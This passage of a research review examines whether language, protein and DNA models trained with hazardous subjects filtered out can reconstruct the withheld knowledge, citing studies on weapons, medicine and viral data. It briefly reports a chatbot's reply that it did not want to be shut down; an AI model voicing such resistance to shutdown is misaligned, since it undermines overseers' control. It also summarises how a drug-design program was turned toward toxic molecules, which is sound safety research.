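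If widening a filter did cause a large drop in accuracy, researchers still wouldn't know whether the additional documents it removed had stated the answers or only helped the model infer them. They would have to search those documents for passages that state the answers, remove only those passages, and train again. If the new model could still answer the questions, it would probably have inferred the answers from the remaining text.

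Influence functions can narrow this search by estimating which training passages contributed to an answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. Let θ be the weights, z a training passage, L(z, θ) the model's loss on it, and f(θ) the log-probability of the answer. The estimated effect on f of giving z slightly more weight in training is

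−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L lists how the loss on the passage changes with each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which explains the minus sign. The gradient ∇f lists how the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the total training loss curves as the weights move, so H⁻¹ shrinks changes that would sharply raise that loss. A passage gets a high score if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable. H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute in full, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation.

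In one case they traced a chatbot's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared short phrases with the reply but were otherwise hardly related to it. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer does not want its crew to leave. If large models answer questions about withheld subjects in the same way, the most influential passages may contain none of the keywords a filter looks for. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by estimated influence instead of by subject, which could remove such passages.

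If the training passages that most influenced a filtered model's answer state that answer, the filter missed them. But a wide spread of weak influences is not by itself a sign of reconstruction, because Grosse and colleagues found that influence is usually spread over many passages even in models with no filtering.

The method also has technical limits. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they may have missed relevant documents. They acknowledge that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly, and they expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits, which combining several facts may require. A later study, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), changes the training data and checks whether the model's internal circuits respond as predicted. For a filtered model, the equivalent test would be to delete the most influential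 passages, retrain, and ask the question again.

Invented facts give researchers the most control, because no existing document can contain them. To measure how much the filter misses, researchers could insert 1,000 fictitious catalogue numbers into documents from the withheld domain before filtering, each in a different document. If a model trained on the unfiltered data learns 500 of them and a model trained on the filtered data learns 10, the filter has missed about 2 percent of those documents. The second model could not have inferred the 10, since nothing else in the training data implies them.

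Researchers can also use invented facts to test for inference. For example, half of the training runs could include scattered hints implying that a fictitious plant dyes wool green, and the other half hints implying that it dyes wool red, with no document stating either colour. A model's general preference for answering "green" would affect both groups equally, so a consistent difference between them must come from the hints. Treutlein and colleagues' coin experiment worked this way. Such a difference would show that a model can infer an unstated fact, but not that it inferred the answers to a real exam, where the hints are usually weaker and the filter may have missed some documents.

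## Language models trained without a subject

Five research teams have trained language models from scratch without a particular subject and measured what the models could still do in that subject. Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. withheld text related to weapons, Rathi and Radford withheld medicine, and Shilov et al. withheld biology. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe et al. (2026) withheld several subjects, including nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and covered the widest range of model sizes.

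The teams' results put an upper limit on reconstruction, though no team set out to measure it. A filtered model can have reconstructed, from adjacent data, at most what it still gets right about the withheld domain. It probably reconstructed less, because documents the filter missed and test shortcuts also raise scores.

### What the models scored on exams

Chen and colleagues tested medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the collection that includes WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent correctly and the filtered model 30.8 percent, each give or take 0.4 points. With chance at 25 percent, the filtered model kept

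(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33 percent reduction. If both scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 41 percent.

Reconstruction may account for little of the remaining two thirds, because both scores are low enough for shortcuts to matter. Always choosing the longest answer on the biology questions would have scored higher than either model did overall.

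Missed documents are also a likely source. The team compared six kinds of classifier on sample documents written by a language model. A large model that followed written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of unwanted documents that a classifier catches with the share of its catches that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But when the team added this classifier as a second step after a smaller one, the filtered model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ from the artificial samples. The smaller classifier, which they finally used alone, scored 0.94 on the same samples, so nobody knows how much unwanted real text it missed. The team checked some of the documents it flagged and found them correctly labelled, but this check could not detect documents it had missed.

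O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models, which differ in where they used only the keyword list and where they also used the classifier to restore documents the list had flagged. The final stage of training used 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, nearly a quarter of it from scientific papers. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects.

| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final stage | WMDP-Bio, robust set | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
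|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

By the formula above, the model with the strictest filter kept 58 percent of the unfiltered model's margin on multiple choice and none of it on the cloze test. The 58 percent is close to the two thirds that Chen and colleagues found. They don't report a cloze test, so their filtered model's score may also overstate its knowledge.

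Comparing the four filtered models also tests whether a model can infer withheld knowledge from related documents. The keyword list caught 8.42 percent of the documents in main pretraining, and many of these were ordinary biology because the list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". Adding the classifier put the documents it judged harmless back into the training data. If they had implied much of the withheld knowledge, scores should have risen. The model filtered with the classifier in both stages scored 0.1 points lower on the multiple-choice test and 1.3 points higher on the cloze test than the model filtered without it in either stage. On tests of this length, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.5 points. The restored documents therefore produced no detectable gain on these tests, either through what they implied or through hazardous passages that the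 classifier had missed.

The models may have been too weak to draw the inferences. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens to save money. Their unfiltered model scores 43 percent on the robust set, while Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights and trained on far more text, scores 65 percent. A model that learns more from its training data might also infer more from it.

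### Medicine withheld, biology kept

Rathi and Radford chose their subjects so that the withheld domain, medicine, was closely related to another. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and the study of disease, but kept non-medical genetics and biochemistry, psychology, public health, and pregnancy and childcare in the training data. They trained on educational web pages because even their largest models did poorly on medical exams after training on unfiltered ordinary web pages.

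The exams were MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance tests, and MedQA, which has clinical questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored around chance on both. They did as well as the unfiltered model on the humanities and on sciences outside biology and medicine, and those with token filtering did slightly worse on biology. So a model could keep nearly all of its biology and still be unable to use it to pass a medical exam. But the filter had also removed human physiology, including many of the facts one would use to work out a clinical answer.

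Rathi and Radford also trained the models to chat and asked them open-ended health questions that people commonly search for. Another language model rated the answers and judged those from token-filtered models to be 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all the filtered models whose answers the paper prints took "cold" at least partly to mean low temperature. One wrongly concluded from this that a cold involves "a lack of heat, usually below 10°C".

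The answers also suggest where the remaining medical knowledge came from. Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with document filtering named chemotherapy, radiation therapy and surgery. A model trained with token removal, in which a blank marker replaces each medical token, recommended "regular lung cleaning". Both had biology in their training data, so biology alone does not explain the correct answer. The first model had probably been trained on documents that mentioned cancer treatment but were mainly about something else. About 77 percent of documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged only 18 percent as medical, so roughly three in five documents contained some medical text and still passed the filter.

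### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford calculated the compute slowdown on medical text by dividing a filtered model's training compute by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. They estimated the latter from a curve of loss against training compute for unfiltered models of several sizes. For the models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

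All the models were compute-optimal, meaning that training text grew in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew with the square of the number of weights. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/84 as many weights (about 22 million) and 1/84 as much training text. For document filtering, the matching unfiltered model would have about 330 million weights.

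The smallest model in the main series had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the curve beyond the measured range. It is safer to conclude that the filtered model did worse on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with nearly 900 times less compute.

A small unfiltered model is also an odd comparison for measuring medical knowledge. Under the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a model with 22 million weights would read about 430 million tokens, perhaps 40 million of them medical. It would write poor English, much worse than the filtered model's, but would have seen far more medicine than the filtered model, which has seen almost none. The match in loss therefore does not mean that the filtered model knows as much medicine as the small one.

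Some of the slowdown may come from unfamiliar medical words, which inflate the loss. Still, both kinds of filter left general biology in place, so the gap between 30 and 7,000 probably comes mainly from the medical text inside otherwise harmless documents. Most of the medical ability that survived document filtering therefore seems to have come from that text rather than from inference.

Relearning results support the same conclusion. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical articles, the model trained with token removal needed about nine times as much text to catch up with the unfiltered model as the one trained with document filtering. The document-filtered model's head start could not have come from biology text, since both models had trained on it.

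None of this means that a filtered model stops improving on the withheld domain. Its medical loss kept falling as the models grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss. Let C be the training compute, and suppose the losses follow

unfiltered loss = A × C⁻ᵃ and filtered loss = B × C⁻ᵇ,

with b smaller than a. Setting the two losses equal shows that the slowdown is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − b/a, so it grows with compute. Take a = 0.05 and b = 0.025 as an illustration. With 100 times more compute, the unfiltered loss falls by 21 percent and the filtered loss by 11 percent. The slowdown rises tenfold, even though the filtered model now predicts medical text better than before.

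The filtered model would not catch up with the unfiltered model if it were trained with 7,000 times more compute. The slowdown means that the unfiltered model reached the same loss with 1/7,000 of the compute. The filtered model's loss falls more slowly as compute increases, so it would need more than 7,000 times as much to close the gap. With the exponents in the illustration, it would need 7,000², or 49 million, times more compute.

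### Withholding the neighbouring subjects too

Rathi and Radford always left biology in the training data, so they could not measure what it contributed. Shilov and colleagues provide such a measurement with two Wikipedia filters. The narrow filter removed biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens, and the wide one also removed neighbouring articles. Their figures of 95 percent less compute for the narrow filter and 96 percent less for the wide one correspond to 20-fold and 25-fold slowdowns. Keeping the neighbouring articles therefore reduced the slowdown on biology by about a fifth, although the percentages are rounded and the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to a little over a third.

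Not all of this small effect is inference, since an article on a disease may describe the bacterium that causes it. However, the effect probably understates what the neighbouring articles contributed. Both filtered models trained for the full number of steps, so the one with fewer subjects trained on more text about history, geography and culture instead. The extra text probably improved its general English, which would have slightly lowered its loss on biology.

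Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on biology until they matched the unfiltered one. The model whose training data had kept the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 85 million tokens of biology, about 7 percent fewer than the 92 million the other model needed.

These are the five studies' most direct measurements of how much adjacent data contributes, and both effects are small. The models were small and trained on 3.7 billion tokens, which is very little for a language model. An encyclopedia's biology also includes many species' names and where they live, which can't be inferred from chemistry. A test limited to derivable facts, such as how a cell gets energy from sugar, might have shown a larger contribution.

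### Recognising medicine without knowing it

A filtered model can carry information about a subject without having learned its content. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. The probes worked only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

To check whether this meant the filtered models had rebuilt some idea of medicine, Rathi and Radford trained other probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. These probes did much worse on token-filtered models than on an unfiltered model, but about as well on document-filtered models, which fits the other signs that document-filtered models had been trained on a fair amount of medical text.

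Their explanation is that the first kind of probe had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Similarly, someone who reads only English can tell that a page is in Finnish, but not whether it comes from a cookbook or a tax form. A probe that detects the withheld domain as a whole is therefore poor evidence of reconstruction, and one that sorts topics within the domain is a better test.

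The failure on subfields also suggests that the models did not apply what they had learned from biology to medicine. The retained data covered nerves and microbes in animals, and a model that could apply this knowledge to medical papers should have been able to tell the two subfields apart. But Rathi and Radford tried the subfield probes only on models with 61 million weights, the smallest in the series, and larger models might succeed.

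Recognising unfamiliar material can help a model learn which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-weight models to refuse health questions but answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. It could do this by refusing whatever was unfamiliar. The model trained with document filtering generalised poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

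### Whether the gap keeps widening

Roland and colleagues wanted a cheaper substitute for filtering. Their method, like the one Shilov and colleagues tested, steers what the model learns about a sensitive subject into separate weights, which the developer can switch off. For comparison, they also trained ordinary filtered models in seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

The retained data were educational web pages, general scientific papers and computer code. In the experiment with models of different sizes, the filtered models were also trained on a collection of virology papers, but not on cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp. The retained data included material closely related to all three, namely other computer science, other physics and other programming languages. The four specialist subjects together had 1 percent as much text as the rest of the data.

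The team measured a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the filtered model's final loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the filtered model took twice as much training to reach that loss, a slowdown of 2. As the models grew, the ratio fell steadily on the withheld subjects but stayed about the same on the retained data. The results for each of the two largest sizes come from a single training run.

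Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models get larger. A small model makes most of its progress on any subject by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned those general patterns, so more of its further progress on nuclear physics comes from learning the physics itself, which the filtered model cannot get from the retained data. They offer this as speculation and did not test it separately.

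Their experiment with children's stories fits the idea. They sorted two million artificial stories into 48 topics and trained small models with some topics left out. A model trained without the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" still reached a ratio of 0.65 on such stories. Stories about deadlines use much the same words and sentences as other stories, so removing the topic withheld little from the model.

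| Withheld text | Study | Weights | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic of children's stories | Roland and colleagues | 26 million | 1.5 |
| Biology articles | Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 20 |
| Biology and three neighbouring subjects | Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 25 |
| Documents about medicine | Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 30 |
| Medical tokens | Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 7,000 |

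The rows differ in subject, filter and method of calculation, so the table as a whole does not show an effect of model size. Within both studies, however, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was wider at larger sizes, for document filtering, token filtering and the filters of Roland and colleagues.

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models does widen, but this does not show that the filtered model has reconstructed less, because the unfiltered model may have learned more. In the medical series, both kinds of model improved, and the unfiltered ones improved faster.

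The slowdown could keep growing even if the filtered model had reconstructed nine tenths of the subject. No model can predict text perfectly, so both loss curves must level off. If the filter missed no documents, the filtered model cannot make up for information that the retained data lack, so its curve levels off at a higher loss. After that, more compute does not lower its loss, and the slowdown grows in direct proportion to the compute used.

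Exam scores would be a better guide, but none of the five studies reports them for filtered models of several sizes. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models were too weak for medical exams to measure the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, and the other two series measured only loss. These results don't show whether the exam accuracy of filtered models rises, falls or stays at chance with model size.

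Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, which they call "U-shaped" scaling. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples that a user or a search tool puts in the prompt. In both cases the model is given the missing information and only has to make good use of it, so neither is reconstruction.

The argument that reconstruction could reverse the trend rests on experiments with unfiltered models, where recent large models combined facts without writing out steps far better than small ones did. The filtered models whose size is public have at most 6.9 billion weights. Researchers have therefore measured the widening gap only among models that can hardly combine facts, and it may not keep widening once models can. In Sobotka and colleagues' study of invented creatures, however, larger models inferred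 less from hints in their training data.

Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even after a reversal. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject would have to reason at length to make up for it, and developers could watch the written reasoning for signs of misuse. This argument is weaker for steps that a model can take without writing them down, but it would still apply to long procedures, where each gap in the model's knowledge calls for more reasoning.

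Experiments on much larger filtered models could settle the question, but the companies best placed to run them have published little. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that the developers who had mentioned such filtering did not say precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. Chen and colleagues give more detail but do not state the size of their models.

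## Protein and molecule models trained without hazardous examples

Almost any text may mention a withheld subject in passing, so it is hard to tell whether a model reconstructed its knowledge of the subject or learned it from documents the filter missed. Biological sequences are easier to filter because database entries usually name the source organism, which lets a developer remove a whole branch of life by its label. Models can also be tested against laboratory measurements, which, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no answer options to exploit. Some developers of biological models already withhold viral data for safety, and one team has trained matched models of five sizes with and without these data.

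### What a protein model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Each of the 20 standard amino acids has its own letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of such strings. The training algorithm hides some letters, and the model gives each amino acid a probability of being the hidden one. Giving all 20 equal probability results in a loss of 3.0 nats per hidden letter.

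Hidden letters are predictable in large part because of shared ancestry. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, is similar in cows, hippos and whales because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Animals with mutations that ruined the protein tended to leave fewer descendants, so the positions it needs to function have changed little. If a developer removed every whale protein from the training data, a model could still predict much of whale myoglobin from the cow and hippo versions. In *ESM3*, the company EvolutionaryScale argues that a model has to learn how evolution moves through the space of possible proteins to fill in the hidden letters.

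A model can apply what it learns from some proteins even to proteins that share no common ancestor with them, because the same physics governs both. Amino acids that repel water tend to end up inside the folded protein, and swapping one for an amino acid that attracts water often makes the protein unstable. This holds across species, so a model can learn it from almost any large collection of proteins.

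Some knowledge does not transfer in either way. Whale myoglobin may have features suited to long dives that no land animal's version would suggest. Spider silk proteins have no close relatives in cows or hippos, so a model that had never seen spider proteins would have to infer them from little more than general physics. Unlike the rules of folding, which are closer to derivable knowledge, the accidents of one lineage's history are closer to arbitrary knowledge.

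A model trained to fill gaps can also estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein. Researchers hide the position and compute

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid).

A strongly negative score means that the new amino acid seems unlikely at that position. To check the scores, researchers compare them with the results of an assay, a laboratory experiment that measures how well many mutated versions of a protein work. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the model and the assay rank the mutations in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

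### The ESM-2 filtering experiment

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with the design of ESM-2, a popular open protein model, in versions with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights. Each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The unfiltered dataset held nearly 50 million sequences. One filter removed all of the roughly 435,000 viral proteins, less than 1 percent of the total. The widest filter also removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that counted as related to viral ones because at least 30 percent of their amino acids matched.

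The team measured the models' prediction loss on proteins kept out of training and compared the models' mutation scores with results from 31 viral and 186 non-viral assays. They also tested whether the models' internal activity revealed which amino acids touch in the folded protein despite being far apart in the chain. For this test they fitted a probe using only 20 non-viral proteins, so the probe itself could not have learned anything about viral shapes.

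The largest model did worse on viral proteins in all three tests when it was trained without them. Its loss rose by 0.173 nats, so the typical probability it gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 16 percent. The correlation between its predictions and the viral assays fell by 0.124, and its precision in finding contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points. Its performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed, apart from a slight improvement in finding contacts. In the smallest model, filtering raised the viral loss by only 0.006 nats and had no detectable effect on the mutation scores. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, as it did for language models.

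Unlike the language studies, the mutation test provides a score other than loss for filtered models of several sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with viral assays rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones. The filtered models therefore gained 36 percent as much from scaling as the unfiltered models did, compared with 99 percent as much on non-viral assays. They still became better at scoring viral mutations as they grew, even though their training data contained no protein labelled as viral.

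The 36 percent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 60 percent. The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

Part of the gain may also come from simple knowledge. A model that learns which amino acids can usually replace which others with little effect will rank mutations better in any protein, including viral ones, even if it has worked out nothing specific to viruses.

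### What the non-viral relatives contributed

The two widest filters both remove every viral protein, so any difference in viral loss between them shows how much the models learned about viral proteins from their non-viral relatives.

| Weights | Extra viral loss with viral proteins removed (nats) | Further loss with relatives removed too (nats) | Relatives' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
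| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | not detectable |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | not detectable |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | 33% |

Keeping the relatives prevented a third of the damage that the widest filter caused in the largest model, but made no measurable difference in the two smallest. Larger models apparently learned more about the withheld proteins from the same adjacent data. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, subjects next to biology contributed only a little, but the experiment used a single small model, so it could not have detected a trend with model size.

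Some of this contribution may not be reconstruction. Retroviruses copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect, and animals have inherited some of these copies for millions of years. Viruses that infect bacteria also leave copies in their hosts. A database may list a protein made from such a copy under the animal or the bacterium, although its sequence is essentially viral. A filter based on the organism's name would keep that protein in the training data, where it would act as a missed document.

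Telling the two apart would require sorting the 1.9 million relatives by origin. If a model lost as much when researchers removed only proteins that cells did not acquire from viruses, inference from shared ancestry would be the better explanation. Until someone does this, the last column is an upper estimate of how much the models inferred from the relatives.

### Training on measurements of harmless proteins

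Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether further training on harmless data would improve the filtered model's viral predictions. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight model trained without viral proteins or their relatives on results from 122 non-viral assays. Its average correlation on 18 viral assays rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the 0.116 gap by which it had trailed the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning.

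The same fine-tuning closed only 33 percent of the gap on a second set of 16 viral assays, which came from another collection and were unrelated to any viral protein in the team's training assays. The 63 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of test.

Both percentages compare a fine-tuned filtered model with an unfiltered model that had no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same non-viral measurements also improved the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning both models narrowed the filtered model's deficit by only about a fifth on each set, from 0.116 to 0.091 on the first and from 0.154 to 0.123 on the second.

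Giving both models the same training shows whether the filter still has an effect, and here it clearly did. The filtered model's own score is the better measure of what that model can do, and it rose by about half without any viral data. A test of the model as released would have missed this improvement.

The experiment does not show whether fine-tuning taught the model new biology or helped it use what it had already learned. For instance, the model may have learned from the measurements how strongly a damaged fold affects a protein's function. Either way, the improvement came from training on non-viral proteins, so it reflects transfer rather than viral assays that filtering missed.

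### Where transfer fell short

Maiwald and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their study. They stress that the models relied on data from a viral family to predict its proteins well and did not readily generalise from other families, as the results of the narrower filters suggest.

Changes in loss during training support this interpretation. Over the last third of training, loss on viral proteins fell by 0.010 nats for the 650-million-weight model trained without viral proteins or their relatives, and by 0.037 nats for the unfiltered model. Training on the retained data was still improving predictions of viral proteins, but much less than training that included viral proteins.

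The 36 percent figure fits this emphasis, since it means nearly two thirds of the usual gain required viral data. The filtered models also started from a low level, and even a correlation of 0.214 leaves most of the ranking of the mutations unexplained.

In the two largest models, filtering reduced scores more on viral assays of fitness, which measure how well a mutated protein does its job, than on viral assays of stability, which measure whether it holds its shape. We would expect this if knowledge of physics transfers between proteins more easily than knowledge of a particular protein's role. However, only six of the viral assays measured stability, while 21 measured fitness, and the two groups covered different proteins, so some of the difference may come from which proteins were in each group.

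Most of the drop in performance was on one family, the retroviruses. They accounted for about 78 percent of the increase in the largest model's loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The average correlation on the six retrovirus assays fell by 0.342, and those six assays accounted for a little over half of the total fall across all 31 viral assays. In another family, with nine assays, the average fell by only 0.018.

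A small fall like that does not by itself show successful reconstruction, because filtering can remove little if the unfiltered model knows little about a family. The unfiltered 3-billion-weight model predicted retroviruses best of all viral families, with a loss of 1.05 nats, compared with 1.64 for the next best. Filtering also tended to worsen predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted better.

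Protein language models represent viral proteins less well than cellular proteins even without data filtering. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that ESM models place viral proteins between well-modelled cellular proteins and random strings of amino acids. Larger models narrow the gap with cellular proteins more for some viral families than for others. A test of reconstruction is therefore most informative for families that the unfiltered model has learned.

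The ESM-2 study has several limitations. All its models share one architecture, which is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models. They trained for 150,000 steps, while the original ESM-2 trained for 500,000, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped. The tests measure loss and correlation, and nobody has established how changes in either affect a person's ability to cause harm. Later training on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance, so the filter's effect lasts only until someone trains the model on them.

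### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

ESM3-open is a publicly released version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion weights. According to EvolutionaryScale's *esm3-sm-open-v1* model card, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government control list. It removed 10.6 million sequences, including any that closely resembled the listed ones. Because ESM3 also accepts descriptions of a protein's function, the company also deleted 14 percent of its keywords so that users could not ask for viral functions by name.

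The developers trained a second model with the same compute but no filtering. On 28 viral assays, the unfiltered model's average correlation was 0.28 and the filtered model's was 0.17. On other proteins, the scores were almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.45.

ESM3-open scored about the same on the viral assays as a fixed table of how readily evolution replaces one amino acid with another. The table contains no information about any particular protein family, so the filtered model's remaining ability was no greater than what general substitution patterns provide. These scores therefore do not mean that ESM3-open had reconstructed 60 percent of the missing knowledge. The developers concluded that it knew essentially nothing about how the tested viral families had evolved.

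The filter had a less dramatic effect on structure prediction. On a scale where 1 means all predicted local distances are accurate, the unfiltered model scored 0.60 on viral proteins and the filtered model scored 0.56. The scales are not comparable, so we cannot say exactly how much more knowledge of shape survived. But like the ESM-2 study, the result suggests that general rules of folding carry over better than the details of a protein family's evolution.

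Evo 2 works with DNA instead of proteins and predicts the next letter in a genome. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights, the larger on 9.3 trillion letters. The paper's 2026 *Nature* version describes the training data as a curated atlas of genomes from all domains of life. The team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), but kept the genomes of eukaryotes themselves and of viruses that infect bacteria.

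These adjacent data did not give Evo 2 any visible ability on the excluded viruses. It predicted their genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses showed no correlation with laboratory measurements. It did well on bacterial and human proteins in the same kind of test, so the scoring method does not explain the poor results. BioNews reported in *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* that the model produced only random DNA when users prompted it for viruses of this kind.

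Brixi and colleagues did not report a matched model trained with the excluded viruses, so their result cannot show how much of the weakness the filter caused. The failure also does not prove that the retained data were uninformative, since the simple substitution table had some success on viral proteins. Evo 2 may hold more information than shows up in its output. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that a linear probe fitted on labelled viral examples could predict mutation effects modestly well from the model's activations, although the labels supplied some of that information.

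### Generators that get help from a test

Models can also propose new proteins and molecules, some of which differ greatly from any known example. EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design a protein that glows green, like those found in jellyfish and corals. It differed from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 amino acids, a 58 percent match.

ESM3 needed more than its training data to design that protein. Researchers gave it part of the structure of a natural fluorescent protein, made 96 of its designs in the laboratory and found one that glowed faintly. They had the model continue from that design, made another 96 and found a much brighter one. Choosing one candidate out of 96 provides at most 6.6 bits of information, so the two rounds of tests could have added at most about 13 bits. The training data also included natural fluorescent proteins, which a filter for such proteins would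 have removed.

The best-known case in chemistry also combined a generator with a test, but the test was software. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues used a commercial program for designing medicines. One part proposes molecules, and other models predict their biological effects, including toxicity. The program normally uses the toxicity predictions to avoid harmful molecules. For a security conference, the researchers examined what would happen if it selected for them instead.

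The program proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known toxic agents, which the researchers said were absent from the generator's training data. This looks like reconstruction of withheld knowledge, and people still cite the study as a warning about what ordinary chemical data may imply. However, Asimov Press noted in *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that the software had only predicted the molecules' toxicity. Earlier evidence confirmed the prediction for the known agents, but nobody had such evidence for the new molecules.

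The toxicity predictor probably contributed much of the missing information. In a harmless version of this setup, a developer removes every sweetener from a generator's training data but connects the generator to a model trained on taste-test results to predict sweetness. The generator produces plausible arrangements of atoms, and the predictor identifies which ones are likely to taste sweet. If the combined program proposes a known sweetener, the generator need not have inferred anything about taste, because that information came from the predictor, whose training data was not filtered.

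A predictor can supply far more information than a small laboratory experiment because it can score thousands of candidates with little compute. Keeping the best one in a thousand adds up to about 10 bits each time, and a program can repeat the selection many times. The generator then mainly proposes plausible molecules, so that compute isn't wasted scoring impossible ones.

The predictor's own training data matter for the same reason. If they included the known agents, the program in effect already had the answer. If they included only related molecules, the predictor had to extrapolate from them, which would be real transfer through shared chemistry. No filter designed to withhold a whole class had removed the agents, so close chemical relatives may have remained in either dataset, as non-viral relatives did in the training data of the ESM-2 models with the narrower filters.

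Some of the known agents may also have appeared by chance. A program that proposes tens of thousands of molecules in a region of chemistry that people have studied for decades will sometimes propose a known one. The study was a demonstration without controls, so it does not show how many known agents would have appeared without the predictor.

A controlled version could use sweeteners. Researchers could remove all known sweeteners, and then their chemical relatives as well, from the data of both the generator and the predictor. They could run the generator with the filtered predictor, with an unfiltered one and with none, and count how many of the removed sweeteners it proposed in the same number of attempts. If any appeared more often with the filtered predictor than with none, that would be evidence of transfer from other molecules. If they appeared only with the unfiltered predictor, the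 generator would have been relying on knowledge from the predictor's unfiltered data.

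## Working out missing knowledge at the time of use

A filtered model can give an answer that is not stored in its weights if it can derive the answer when a user asks. Without written steps, a model can chain together only a few facts in a single forward pass. Writing out a chain of thought lets it spread the derivation over many passes and combine more facts. It can also reread its work, abandon an approach that fails and try another.

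A cloze test can't show whether a model can work out missing knowledge at the time of use, because the test only compares the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made answers. The filtered language models whose sizes are known are also probably too small to derive much. Better evidence comes from small models whose training text stops at an early date, and from large unfiltered models working on problems that nobody had solved.

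### Models that have read nothing recent

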